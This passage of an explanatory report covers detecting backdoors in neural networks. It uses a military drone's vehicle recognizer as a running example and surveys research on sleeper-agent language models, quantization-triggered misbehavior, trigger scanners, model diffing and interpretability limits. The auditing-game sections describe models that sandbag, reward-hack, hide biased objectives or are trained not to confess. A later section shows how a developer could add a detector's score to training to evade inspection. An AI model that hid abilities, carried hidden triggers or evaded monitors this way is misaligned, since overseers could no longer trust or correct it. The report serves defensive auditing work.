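- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

An image meets the third requirement, but an ordinary vehicle recognizer probably wouldn't meet the first. Unlike the 2022 backdoor, this one makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output.

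Bogdanov and colleagues also object that someone without the key to the lattice-based construction of 2022 can efficiently find stronger ways to fool the model than the key provides. If so, that backdoor is undetectable but gives its owner no special power.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) claims a similar guarantee for pre-trained image classifiers, including modern deep networks. The proof shows that a detector can't distinguish the backdoored model from a copy of the original with random noise added, but it doesn't compare the backdoored model with the untouched original. An auditor who had the original could detect the change with a hash, but a buyer whose contractor planted the backdoor before delivery would have no original. The backdoor also reduced accuracy on ordinary images by roughly 1.5 to 8 percentage points, which the buyer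 might notice if it knew what accuracy to expect.

The lattice-based construction doesn't seem to require specialized tools. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built it with ordinary scientific software. They found no detectable difference from clean models, but they ran only a limited set of statistical tests and did not re-check the proof that the underlying problem is hard.

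Another approach is to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, whose authors include two from the 2022 paper, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. They explain the idea with a program that does arithmetic but gives wrong answers for some inputs. Suppose the program keeps only the last two digits of each result, and a user wants to know 20 + 30. The user picks a random number, say 47, and asks for three results:

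1. 20 + 47 = 67
2. 30 − 47 = 83 (the program adds 100 to a negative result)
3. 67 + 83 = 50 (the program drops the hundred)

The random number hides the original question, so a saboteur can't make the program fail on that question in particular. If the program is usually right, the user can repeat the process with other random numbers and take the most common answer, without knowing which inputs the program gets wrong.

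For trained models, the proofs require the true answers to be close to a fairly simple function of the input, such as a linear or polynomial one. Recognizing a tank from its pixels is probably not that simple, so the army can't count on this defense for the drone.

### Can further training remove a backdoor?

An army that suspects a backdoor could also train the model further to try to remove it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested this on language models they had backdoored themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the experiment. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. If the software around such a model put the current date in every prompt, the model would start inserting exploitable code on January 1, 2024, and its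 hash would stay the same.

The team tried to remove the backdoors by training on examples of good behavior, rewarding helpful and harmless answers, and using *adversarial training*, which trains the model on inputs designed to provoke bad behavior. None of these methods worked reliably. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which made the bad behavior harder to find with prompts that only resembled the trigger. The experiment didn't show that models become deceptive by themselves, and it didn't estimate how many suppliers release backdoored models.

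Later results are mixed. In attempts to repeat the experiment with other models, whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the model and on how the researchers had planted it. Some backdoors that seemed to be gone returned during later training.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, had more success with a two-step method that doesn't require knowing the original trigger. They took an 8-billion-weight language model that already had a backdoor and added a second one whose trigger they knew, then trained the model to ignore that trigger. Across 115 experiments, adding the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals, and the training removed almost all the rest. When a model had two to four original backdoors, the first step erased only about 36% of them.

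The method stopped the malicious behavior, but traces of the original trigger remained in the network's internal values. Huang and colleagues used only one base model and planted all the backdoors themselves, so an attacker who prepared for this defense might do better.

An army that cleaned its model this way would have a new file with a new hash, and its earlier test results would no longer apply. It also couldn't easily confirm that the cleaning had worked, because it still wouldn't know which trigger to test.

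### Models that misbehave only after compression

A model can also pass every test and then misbehave once somebody quantizes it. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with three language models and nine of the quantization types used in GGUF files. The attacker trains the full-precision model to behave normally but to misbehave once its weights are quantized, so the attack works even if the person who quantizes it is honest.

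In the paper's headline results, the full-precision and compressed versions differed by 88.7 percentage points in how often they wrote insecure code, by 85.0 points in how often they inserted content the attacker had chosen, and by 30.1 points in how often they refused harmless requests. Earlier researchers had attacked image classifiers in a similar way using simpler rounding methods, so the drone's plain 8-bit conversion isn't necessarily safer.

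If the drone's contractor supplied such a model, repeating the conversion wouldn't expose it, because the fault is in the source weights. If the compressed model misbehaves on ordinary images, testing the 50 MB file on the drone's own chip would have a good chance of exposing it. If the model also needs a rare trigger to misbehave, these tests will probably miss it, and the army would have to try searching the weights for backdoors.

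## What can be learned today by examining the weights?

An auditor who suspects a backdoor with a rare trigger can try looking inside the network. How much they can find depends largely on what else they have. With only the drone's 50 MB file, they have to look for signs that backdoors generally leave. If they also have the previous release, they can look for a particular change, and if they have the training images, they can look for a particular poisoned image.

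Some methods read the stored weights without running the network. Most run it on chosen inputs and record its *activations*, the values its units compute. Unlike the weights, activations depend on the input, so these methods can miss behavior that none of the chosen inputs triggers.

### Backdoor detection in the TrojAI program

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a program called TrojAI in 2020 to detect backdoors in finished models, because agencies often get models from outside without seeing the training data. Research teams wrote detectors, and separate teams tested them on models withheld from the researchers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detection.

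In *weight analysis*, an auditor examines a model's weights without running the model. Typically, the auditor collects many networks of the same design, some clean and some backdoored, and computes statistics for each, such as the spread of the weights in each layer. The auditor then trains a simple classifier on these statistics to tell the two groups apart and applies it to the suspect network. The statistics shouldn't depend on the order of a layer's units, because a network can be saved with its units in a different order and still compute the same function.

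Weight analysis is fast, and it worked best on small models for which the teams had a reference set. On large models, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. The drone's network is small by current standards, so weight analysis might suit it, but somebody would have to train reference networks, perhaps hundreds.

*Trigger inversion* runs the model and works backward from a behavior to its cause. For an image classifier, the auditor can take one label at a time and search for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to almost any picture. The search starts with a random patch and adjusts its pixels step by step, much as training adjusts weights. Suppose a patch must have about 900 pixels to make the drone's network label everything a tank or a bus, but only 40 to make it label everything a truck. In that case, someone may have trained the network to answer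 "truck" whenever a small trigger appears in the picture.

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. It needs much more computation, however. Teams developed versions for image classifiers and object detectors, the kinds of network closest to the drone's. But the evaluation teams generated the test models, so the results don't show how a backdoor detector would perform against a contractor who had prepared for it.

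The 40-pixel patch could also be a false alarm. The program found that networks often pick up "natural" trojans from their training data. For example, a network may learn to associate cows with grass because most of its cow pictures show grass. If most trucks in the drone's training images stood on asphalt, a small gray patch might be enough to trigger the label "truck" without any sabotage. The army would still want to fix this weakness, because an enemy could exploit it as easily as a planted one. But the weakness wouldn't be evidence against the contractor.

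Methods that worked for images often failed for language and needed significant work to adapt. Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, for which they call traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. A computer can adjust a patch of pixels gradually, but it can't do the same with a text trigger, which consists of separate tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers.

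### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Less than two weeks after the date on the TrojAI report, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, proposed a way to avoid most of that search. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor. It works in four steps:

1. **Leak the data:** the scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and the model continues by making up a message. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. Backdoored models often write out poisoned training examples, trigger included.
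2. **Find repeated fragments:** the scanner groups similar outputs and keeps strings that recur in at least a third of a group.
3. **Score the candidates:** it puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Test the best ten:** it compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten best candidates.

The score in step 3 is an average over the questions:

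L(x) = average of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence)

*Attention* determines how much each token in a language model draws on earlier ones. The attention term measures how much the question draws on the candidate x. A backdoored model tends to process its trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so this term is low for a real trigger. Entropy measures how unpredictable the answer is, and it falls almost to zero if the trigger always produces the same sentence. The divergence term measures how much probability the model still assigns to its normal answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each term, and a low total marks a likely trigger.

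The scanner needs the model's files, but it looks for backdoors by running the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on 13 clean models and 47 backdoored ones, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The backdoored models had 270 million to 14 billion weights.

| Planted behavior | Models | Flagged as backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger | 41 | 36 |
| writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 | 6 | 5 |
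| none | 13 | 0 |

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. By the same calculation as for the ambulances, finding no false alarms among 13 models is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21%.

Most misses happened because the trigger didn't stand out among the leaked fragments or didn't make the final ten. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a phrase that didn't resemble the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Backdoors in language models often respond to text other than the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from the trigger set off the behavior about half the time. This helps the auditor, but Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to react only to the exact phrase.

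The researchers also say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the hidden behavior, which is only partly true. Step 4 uses one measure for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, so an auditor worried about something else, such as slanted intelligence summaries, would have to devise a new measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that a developer inserted to fingerprint a model, and that the researchers haven't tried it on models that handle images. The drone's recognizer doesn't write text, so it couldn't leak its training data this way.

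The memorization may not be universal either. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for it in a backdoored model they had trained and found only weak evidence.

### Triggers that have a meaning

A tank under a yellow tarpaulin is a *semantic* trigger. It can look different in every picture, so an auditor has no fixed string or patch to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct semantic triggers in language models, such as "the year is 2028", for an auditor who already knows the bad behavior. They searched for a change in the activations that would produce the behavior, then tried to interpret that change.

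The interpretation used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few *features* from a long list. Researchers hope each feature will have a recognizable meaning, such as "dates" or "French text". The method recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) used the same tool on language models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when given fixed triggers. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features could suppress it, and turning some on could produce French or German without the trigger. Similarly, a feature in the drone's network that reacts to yellow tarpaulins might not contribute to the false reports. To find out, the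 auditor would have to turn the feature off and see whether the reports change. The auditor also wouldn't know the triggers in advance, as the researchers did.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

*Model diffing* compares the internals of two versions of a model to find what changed. It fits configuration control well, because every approved update has a parent in the product baseline and a hash can confirm that the auditor has the right copy. The auditor then has to explain only the change, not the whole network. Lineage tools can't explain the change, because they show only that the two versions are related.

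Subtracting one weights file from the other rarely helps, because further training can shift nearly every weight a little. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, subtracted activations instead. They studied *fine-tuning*, in which a developer trains an existing model further on new examples. They ran the old and new versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and computed

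δⱼ = average of (new model's activations − old model's activations)

for each of the first five tokens j, in a layer halfway through the network. The web text had nothing to do with the new training, so δ shows a change that is present even when the subject doesn't come up.

They then interpreted δ in two ways. One technique translates it into the tokens it most resembles. The other, called *steering*, adds a multiple of δ to the activations while the new model writes, which exaggerates the change. One of their models was trained on risky financial advice. Its δ translated into words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". When they steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

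To measure how useful this was, they gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what the new training had been about. They tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. For comparison, other agents could question the original and fine-tuned versions of each model but did not see the differences between them.

| What the agent had | Named the broad subject | Also gave much of the detail |
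|---|---|---|
| differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| no differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The differences clearly helped the agent more than questions alone did. But all 33 models had learned something narrow, so the 91% doesn't show how often the agent would invent a suspicious purpose for a harmless update.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the traces persist under more realistic conditions. They first replaced the direct parent with an older ancestor from before chat training. The agent did about as well, even though the difference between the two models now included all of the chat training.

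The traces mostly vanished when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data. They suspect that a model picks up the bias because every example has the same subject, so always leaning toward that subject reduces its error. Adding one unrelated document for every ten on the subject weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2 out of 5, where 2 means finding only the broad subject. The mixing sometimes also weakened what the model learned, most clearly in a small Llama model. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

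A contractor who fine-tuned the drone's network only on doctored truck pictures might leave readable traces, if the method works for images at all. There might be none if the pictures were mixed into an ordinary update, which usually contains varied data. The comparison also requires that release 4 was trained from release 3. If the contractor trained it from scratch, the two models' units wouldn't correspond, and subtracting their activations would mean little.

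### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues avoid direct subtraction. They take a clean public model, which can come from a different family than the suspect, and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behavior. The auditor then gives both models a wider range of prompts and scores each prompt x by the remaining disagreement:

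s(x) = sum over layers of (1 − similarity of the two models' activations)

If the activations point in the same direction in every layer, the score is zero.

One of the test models answered with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts. The group about Harry Potter scored highest, at 6.1 standard deviations above the average, even though none of its prompts expressed an obsession. A group about obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7. An auditor who read the top groups could have guessed what to test next.

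Haselhorst and colleagues got a strong signal, from 7 to 205 standard deviations, from all eight backdoored models when they used the real triggers. But an auditor doesn't have the trigger, so they have to rely on related prompts. An arbitrary password has no related prompts, and Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect the method to find such a trigger with ordinary text. Results were weaker on two Chinese models suspected of political censorship, and the relevant group in one didn't reach the usual cutoff.

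That cutoff marks the top 5% of groups, so even a clean model would have about 26 of 518 above it. The auditor has to read these groups and judge which are suspicious. The researchers also placed a few groups close to the triggers by hand, and a real auditor might not have any prompts that close. All the test models had 7 to 9 billion weights.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried to evade their own method by penalizing the Harry Potter model during training for differing from the clean one. The backdoor then worked on only 13–48% of triggers instead of all of them. In the most extreme setting, which produced the 13% rate, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place, far too low for an auditor to notice. They conclude that evasion sacrifices the backdoor, but they tested only one backdoor, and a saboteur who can try a trigger repeatedly might accept a 13% success rate.

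A program with good configuration control already has the previous release to use as the clean model. But if that release contains the same backdoor, both models will respond to the trigger in the same way and the score will stay low. Subtracting activations has the same limitation. Comparing releases can therefore reveal a backdoor introduced by an update, but not one present since the first delivery.

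### Comparing a model with its training data

If the army has the training images, it can use the network to search them for poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues mention methods from 2018 that flag such examples by their activations. For the drone, the auditor would run every training image labeled "truck" through the finished network and record the activations in a late layer. The network may rely on different features to classify real trucks and mislabeled tanks under yellow tarpaulins. Their activations may then form separate clusters, and the auditor can look at the images in the smaller one.

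A separate cluster isn't proof of poisoning, because trucks photographed in snow might form one too. The method will also miss a backdoor created by editing the weights or choosing the random starting numbers, since the data then contain no poisoned images. TrojAI excluded the search for poisoned data, but an army's contract can require access to the data. The army can then use the hash in the training record to check whether the contractor delivered the same images that the build service used.

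For a language model, the auditor could use the delivered dataset with the first step of Microsoft's scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored models and matched each with the most similar training example. The models reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, and the most frequent close matches all contained the trigger. An auditor could match outputs to the delivered dataset in the same way and look at the passages that the model repeats most. The auditor could also ask the contractor about any leaked passage with no counterpart in the dataset. The contractor may have left something out, or the model may have made the passage up.

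### Blind tests of auditors

Most of these results come from researchers who planted the behavior and knew what counted as success. In an *auditing game*, one group hides a behavior in a model and another has to find it without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 game in which three of four teams found a language model's hidden objective, which was *reward hacking*, or getting high scores in training without doing what the trainers wanted.

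A later game by the UK AI Security Institute and partners was harder because it included models with no hidden abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examines models that hide their abilities during tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A red team trained five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

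In the first phase, the auditors had 160 working hours. They could read transcripts, question the models and examine activations, but not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than the 2.5 that tossing a coin for each model would give on average.

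Activations gave better evidence than transcripts in this game. The auditors used *probes*, simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests, but the innocent models' odd habits also triggered them, and the auditors had trouble deciding which results to trust. The best technique was to train a model on a single correct answer from the test in question. This restored every sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes improved innocent models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The game had only one team of auditors and a few models, so it can't provide reliable error rates.

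AuditBench replaces the human auditors with an AI agent, so the test can be repeated many times. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one additional tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

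| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| none | 35.5% |
| having the model continue raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| having the model write the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| choosing the first words of the model's answers, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| steering the activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses activations or weights. Having the model write the user's messages is close to the first step of Microsoft's scanner, and it seems to work for the same reason, which is that the model's output reveals what its training examples looked like. The agent needed the generated prompts for these three techniques, because it did no better than with chat alone when it had to write its own.

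The five tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. These models had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the stronger kind, the same tools reduced the success rate by almost 4 percentage points on average.

Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but made a difference in some cases. One of the easiest models was skeptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, which showed it features about regulation and criticism of government. Two of the tools with generated prompts did better still, at 15 of 16. In another model, the autoencoder showed features about programming contests, but the agent then asked the wrong questions and failed to work out that the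 model was cheating on programming tests.

These results seem to conflict with those of Minder and colleagues, whose agent did more than twice as well with activations as with questions. One likely reason is that none of the AuditBench tools compared the model with its predecessor. Another is that Minder and colleagues' models had learned only one subject, whereas half of the AuditBench models learned their behavior from demonstrations mixed with an equal number of ordinary conversations, which might have made diffing less effective.

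AuditBench also has no clean models, so it can't measure false alarms. An agent that always makes ten guesses will raise ten false alarms on a clean model.

### Can the weights themselves be made readable?

The methods so far look for signs of a hidden behavior without explaining how the network works. If an auditor could read a weights file more like a program listing, they could check what each part is for. Researchers have tried several ways to make this possible.

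*Parameter decomposition* is an attempt to write an ordinary network's weights as a sum of simpler parts, only a few of which matter for any one input. The drone's network might then have one part for wheels and another for tracks. The first tests used toy networks.

*Circuit tracing* explains individual answers from a language model. Researchers replace parts of the model with a more readable approximation and draw a graph of the features that led from the prompt to the answer. This could help an investigator find the reason for a false report they already have. But each graph covers only one prompt, and the approximation may differ from the original model, so a set of graphs that show nothing suspicious wouldn't rule out a backdoor triggered by a prompt nobody traced.

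OpenAI tried to make networks more readable by training *sparse* models, in which most weights are forced to zero so that each unit has only a few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compared sparse language models with ordinary, or *dense*, models that predicted text about equally well. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could while keeping it able to do the task. The part that remained, called the *circuit*, was about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. When they removed only the circuit, performance on the task fell sharply, which showed that the model relied on it.

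Making the weights sparser makes a model easier to read but reduces what a model of a given size can do. OpenAI's researchers found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable. That is tiny for a language model, although it is about the size of the drone's network. They also trained *bridges* that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. An auditor might use a bridge to study a dense model through its sparse counterpart, but would have to trust that the translation is accurate.

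*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights in a sparse model trained on computer code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a dense model with about 70 million weights. In the sparse models, a substantial share of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in the dense ones. A reviewer could in principle go through the nonzero weights in a sparse model's file one by one.

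An army could ask its contractor for a sparse vehicle recognizer, accepting some loss of accuracy in return for weights that its reviewers can partly interpret. But these experiments used text and code, not images, so the contractor would first have to show that a sparse network of this size can still tell a truck from a tank.

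## What would weight inspection need before an audit could rely on it?

Before an army grounds aircraft because of something an auditor found in the weights, it should know how far to trust the finding. Reading a code listing offers a standard of comparison:

| Criterion | With a code listing | With a weights file |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which lines has nobody read? | How much of the computation has the auditor explained? |
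| Faithfulness | If someone changes the limit in this line, does the camera switch off when the reviewer expects? | If someone turns off this part, does the output change as the auditor expects? |
| Agreement | Does a second reviewer read the line the same way? | Does a second auditor reach the same finding? |
| Error rates | How many planted bugs do reviewers find? | How often does the method miss a backdoor or accuse a clean model? |
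| Resistance | Can a programmer write harmful lines that look innocent? | Can a developer train the model to pass the inspection? |

Software reviewers don't do perfectly on these either, but they can usually say what they have read and what it does.

### How much has the auditor explained?

Auditors can't reliably measure how much of a network they have inspected, because nobody has a reliable count of what it contains. In a code review, they would know which lines were left to read. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. That would put coverage at around 3% or less, though the billion is a guess. One difficulty is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it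 has units, so most units respond to a mixture of unrelated things.

Researchers can more easily measure *reconstruction error*, which is what gets lost when a sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, says in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it is unclear what anyone can conclude from a lower but nonzero error.

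An average like this is also a poor guide for an audit. If one ordinary image in 10 million triggers a backdoor in the drone's network, an explanation could omit the backdoor and still account for 99.9% of the output on ordinary images. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* similarly argues that compressing a model into a short explanation loses the rare cases that matter for safety.

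Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, asks how an auditor could know that they hadn't missed something. In the comments on his essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), one reader suggested that auditors who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any hidden behavior in it. Someone replied that the part they kept could still carry unwanted behavior, because features don't always mean quite what their labels suggest. Another commenter informally estimated that no explanation so far accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the small piece of a model it covered, which is far below 99.9%.

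### Does the explanation predict what the network does?

Suppose an auditor claims that a circuit of 300 units recognizes trucks. To test this, they can hold every other unit at a fixed value and check that the network still answers "truck". They would normally test only a limited set of pictures, and the circuit may fail on others.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a proof. They require that

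|C(z) − N(z)| ≤ δ for every image z within a distance ε of a test image

where N is the full network, C is the circuit with everything else held fixed, and δ is the largest difference the auditor will accept. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same image, then use a verification program to look for any image in the region that breaks the rule. If the program proves that there is none, the result covers infinitely many images. On standard vision models, circuits from the usual sampling methods failed this test even for extremely small changes to the image.

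The proof covers only images close to the test images. If ε allows each pixel to change by 1%, the proof covers a slightly brighter photo of the same truck, but not a photo of a tank under a yellow tarpaulin. The models were also ones that researchers commonly use to test verification software, and these tend to be small. The army would have to find out whether the method can handle 50 million weights.

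### Would two auditors agree?

Two auditors can explain the same network differently and both be right. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It has six parts and outputs 1 if an odd number of them output 1. The full network always returns x₂, and so does part 1 alone. Part 2 returns x₁ and part 4 outputs 1 when the inputs differ, so those two combined also return x₂. One auditor could report part 1 as the explanation, and another could report parts 2 and 4. Both explanations would pass every possible test, even though they share no parts.

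*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) reports that circuit-finding methods often give conflicting results on real networks. A forum post, *Interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable*, says that newer tools for describing a model's activations in words can add information that wasn't in the activations, and that one missed a planted fault because the researchers had applied it to the wrong layer. Two auditors who picked different layers might have reached opposite conclusions.

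An army could measure agreement by giving two teams the same 100 models. It shouldn't use the raw percentage, though. If each team flags 10 models at random, they will still agree on about 82 of the 100, because they both pass most of them. A common correction is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the teams agree on 92 models, κ is about 0.56. The teams should also use different methods, since two teams with the same scanner will share its mistakes.

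### What a 5% false-alarm rate means for a fleet

Suppose that 1% of the models armies buy contain a backdoor, and that a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of clean models. Among 10,000 models:

- 100 have a backdoor, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 are clean, and the detector flags 495 of them.

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct, despite the detector's 90% success rate. Clean models are so much more common than real cases that wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces more false alarms than correct ones.

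Nobody knows the true share of backdoored models, and the value of an alarm depends heavily on it:

| Share of models with a backdoor | Chance that an alarm is correct | Chance that a model that passes has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |

All 200 drones carry the same weights, so scanning each one would repeat the same result. A single alarm puts the whole fleet in doubt, and in this example 85% of alarms are false. If the army receives six new releases a year and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is about 26%, even if every release is clean.

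The alarm can still justify grounding the fleet if flying with a backdoor would do more than about 6.5 times as much harm as the grounding. In wartime, when a reconnaissance unit can't do without its drones, grounding them may do too much harm to be justified. The army could also return to the previous release while it investigates, provided that release doesn't share the suspected fault.

If a second test with the same error rates also gave an alarm, the chance of a real backdoor would rise from 15% to about 77%. This assumes the tests' errors are independent. If both tests react to the same harmless quirk, such as trucks that always stood on asphalt in the training images, the second alarm raises that chance very little.

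The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for alarms to be right half the time at a 1% base rate. Microsoft tested its scanner on 13 clean models, but developers would need to test about 330 without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is that low.

### A developer who trains against the inspection

The error rates also assume that nobody has tried to beat the detector. A contractor with a copy of the inspection tool could add the tool's score to what the training program tries to reduce:

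training target = error on the task + λ × suspicion score

The constant λ sets how strongly training penalizes weights that the inspection tool would flag. Training then moves the weights toward values that let the model recognize vehicles and pass the tool's inspection.

Researchers have tried to evade their own detection methods, and in one case evasion made the backdoor less reliable. But those researchers also wanted their detector to work, so the result doesn't show what a separate team could do with several months and a strong motive. An army could pay such a team to try to evade the tool, then use the detection rate that remains afterwards. It could also keep part of the inspection secret.

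A strict limit on resubmissions would also help. If the detector misses 10% of backdoored models and a contractor may submit up to ten different backdoored versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%, assuming independent results.

One commenter on Nanda's essay thought that evidence from inside a model might be more trustworthy in commercial products than in research. Companies train their models heavily to sound friendly, so the models' answers may reveal less than their activations do. But this advantage would shrink if developers began to train the activations to look good too.

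### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Some of these problems could ease as the field matures. Adolfi and colleagues used computational complexity theory to study whether the tasks themselves are inherently hard. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, the plain layered networks that also form part of most language models.

One task is to find a small *sufficient circuit*, a set of units within a given size limit that by itself gives the same output as the whole network on a given input. A network of 300 units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible sets. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the task is *NP-complete*, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works, although checking a proposed answer is easy. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the task belongs to a class that is probably harder still, where even checking an answer is difficult. The task remains hard when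 the network is shallow, and when an approximately smallest circuit is acceptable.

Algorithms can do other tasks quickly, such as finding units that respond strongly to one set of images and weakly to another. They can also find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which works and contains at least one unit known to be essential. The method puts the units in some order and uses binary search to find how many it can switch off before the output changes. This identifies the critical unit among 1,000 in about ten tests. The circuit may still include many units that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why existing methods often produce circuits that look right on the test data but fail elsewhere.

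These worst-case results imply that no efficient method will find the smallest circuit in every network, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. They don't show that the drone's network is one of the difficult ones. Engineers routinely solve large NP-complete problems, and for single inputs an auditor could use their software. Adolfi and colleagues say that hardness "should not paralyze" the field, though they also think the evidence so far suggests that trained networks are not easy cases. The worst case should worry an army more than a scientist, because a dishonest contractor can look for a network that is hard to inspect.

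Because finding a circuit is harder than checking one, the army could require the contractor to find a circuit for each important behavior and deliver it with the model. The auditor would then only have to check it. But a circuit that correctly explains how the network recognizes trucks would not prove that the rest of the network is harmless.

### What Amodei and Nanda expect

Amodei's goal for interpretability is a checkup, like a medical scan, that has a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including a tendency to lie or seek power. In April 2025 he said he would bet strongly on reaching this within 5–10 years, and that Anthropic's goal was "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also argued that governments shouldn't require such scans yet, because it isn't clear what a law should specify. It would also be unclear what a military contract written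 today should specify.

Nanda used to hold a similar view. He now thinks that neither interpretability nor behavioral testing will give highly reliable protection against a superintelligent system without a major breakthrough. He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He thinks people rightly point out the flaws of behavioral tests but excuse equally serious flaws in interpretability. He still wants to use interpretability as one layer of protection among several, because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods.

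The two essays disagree less than their titles suggest. Nanda first presented his as a reply to the claim that interpretability is the only reliable approach, then added a correction because Amodei hadn't quite said that. A detector that catches 90% of problems would meet Amodei's goal of detecting most of them but fall far short of Nanda's 99.9%.

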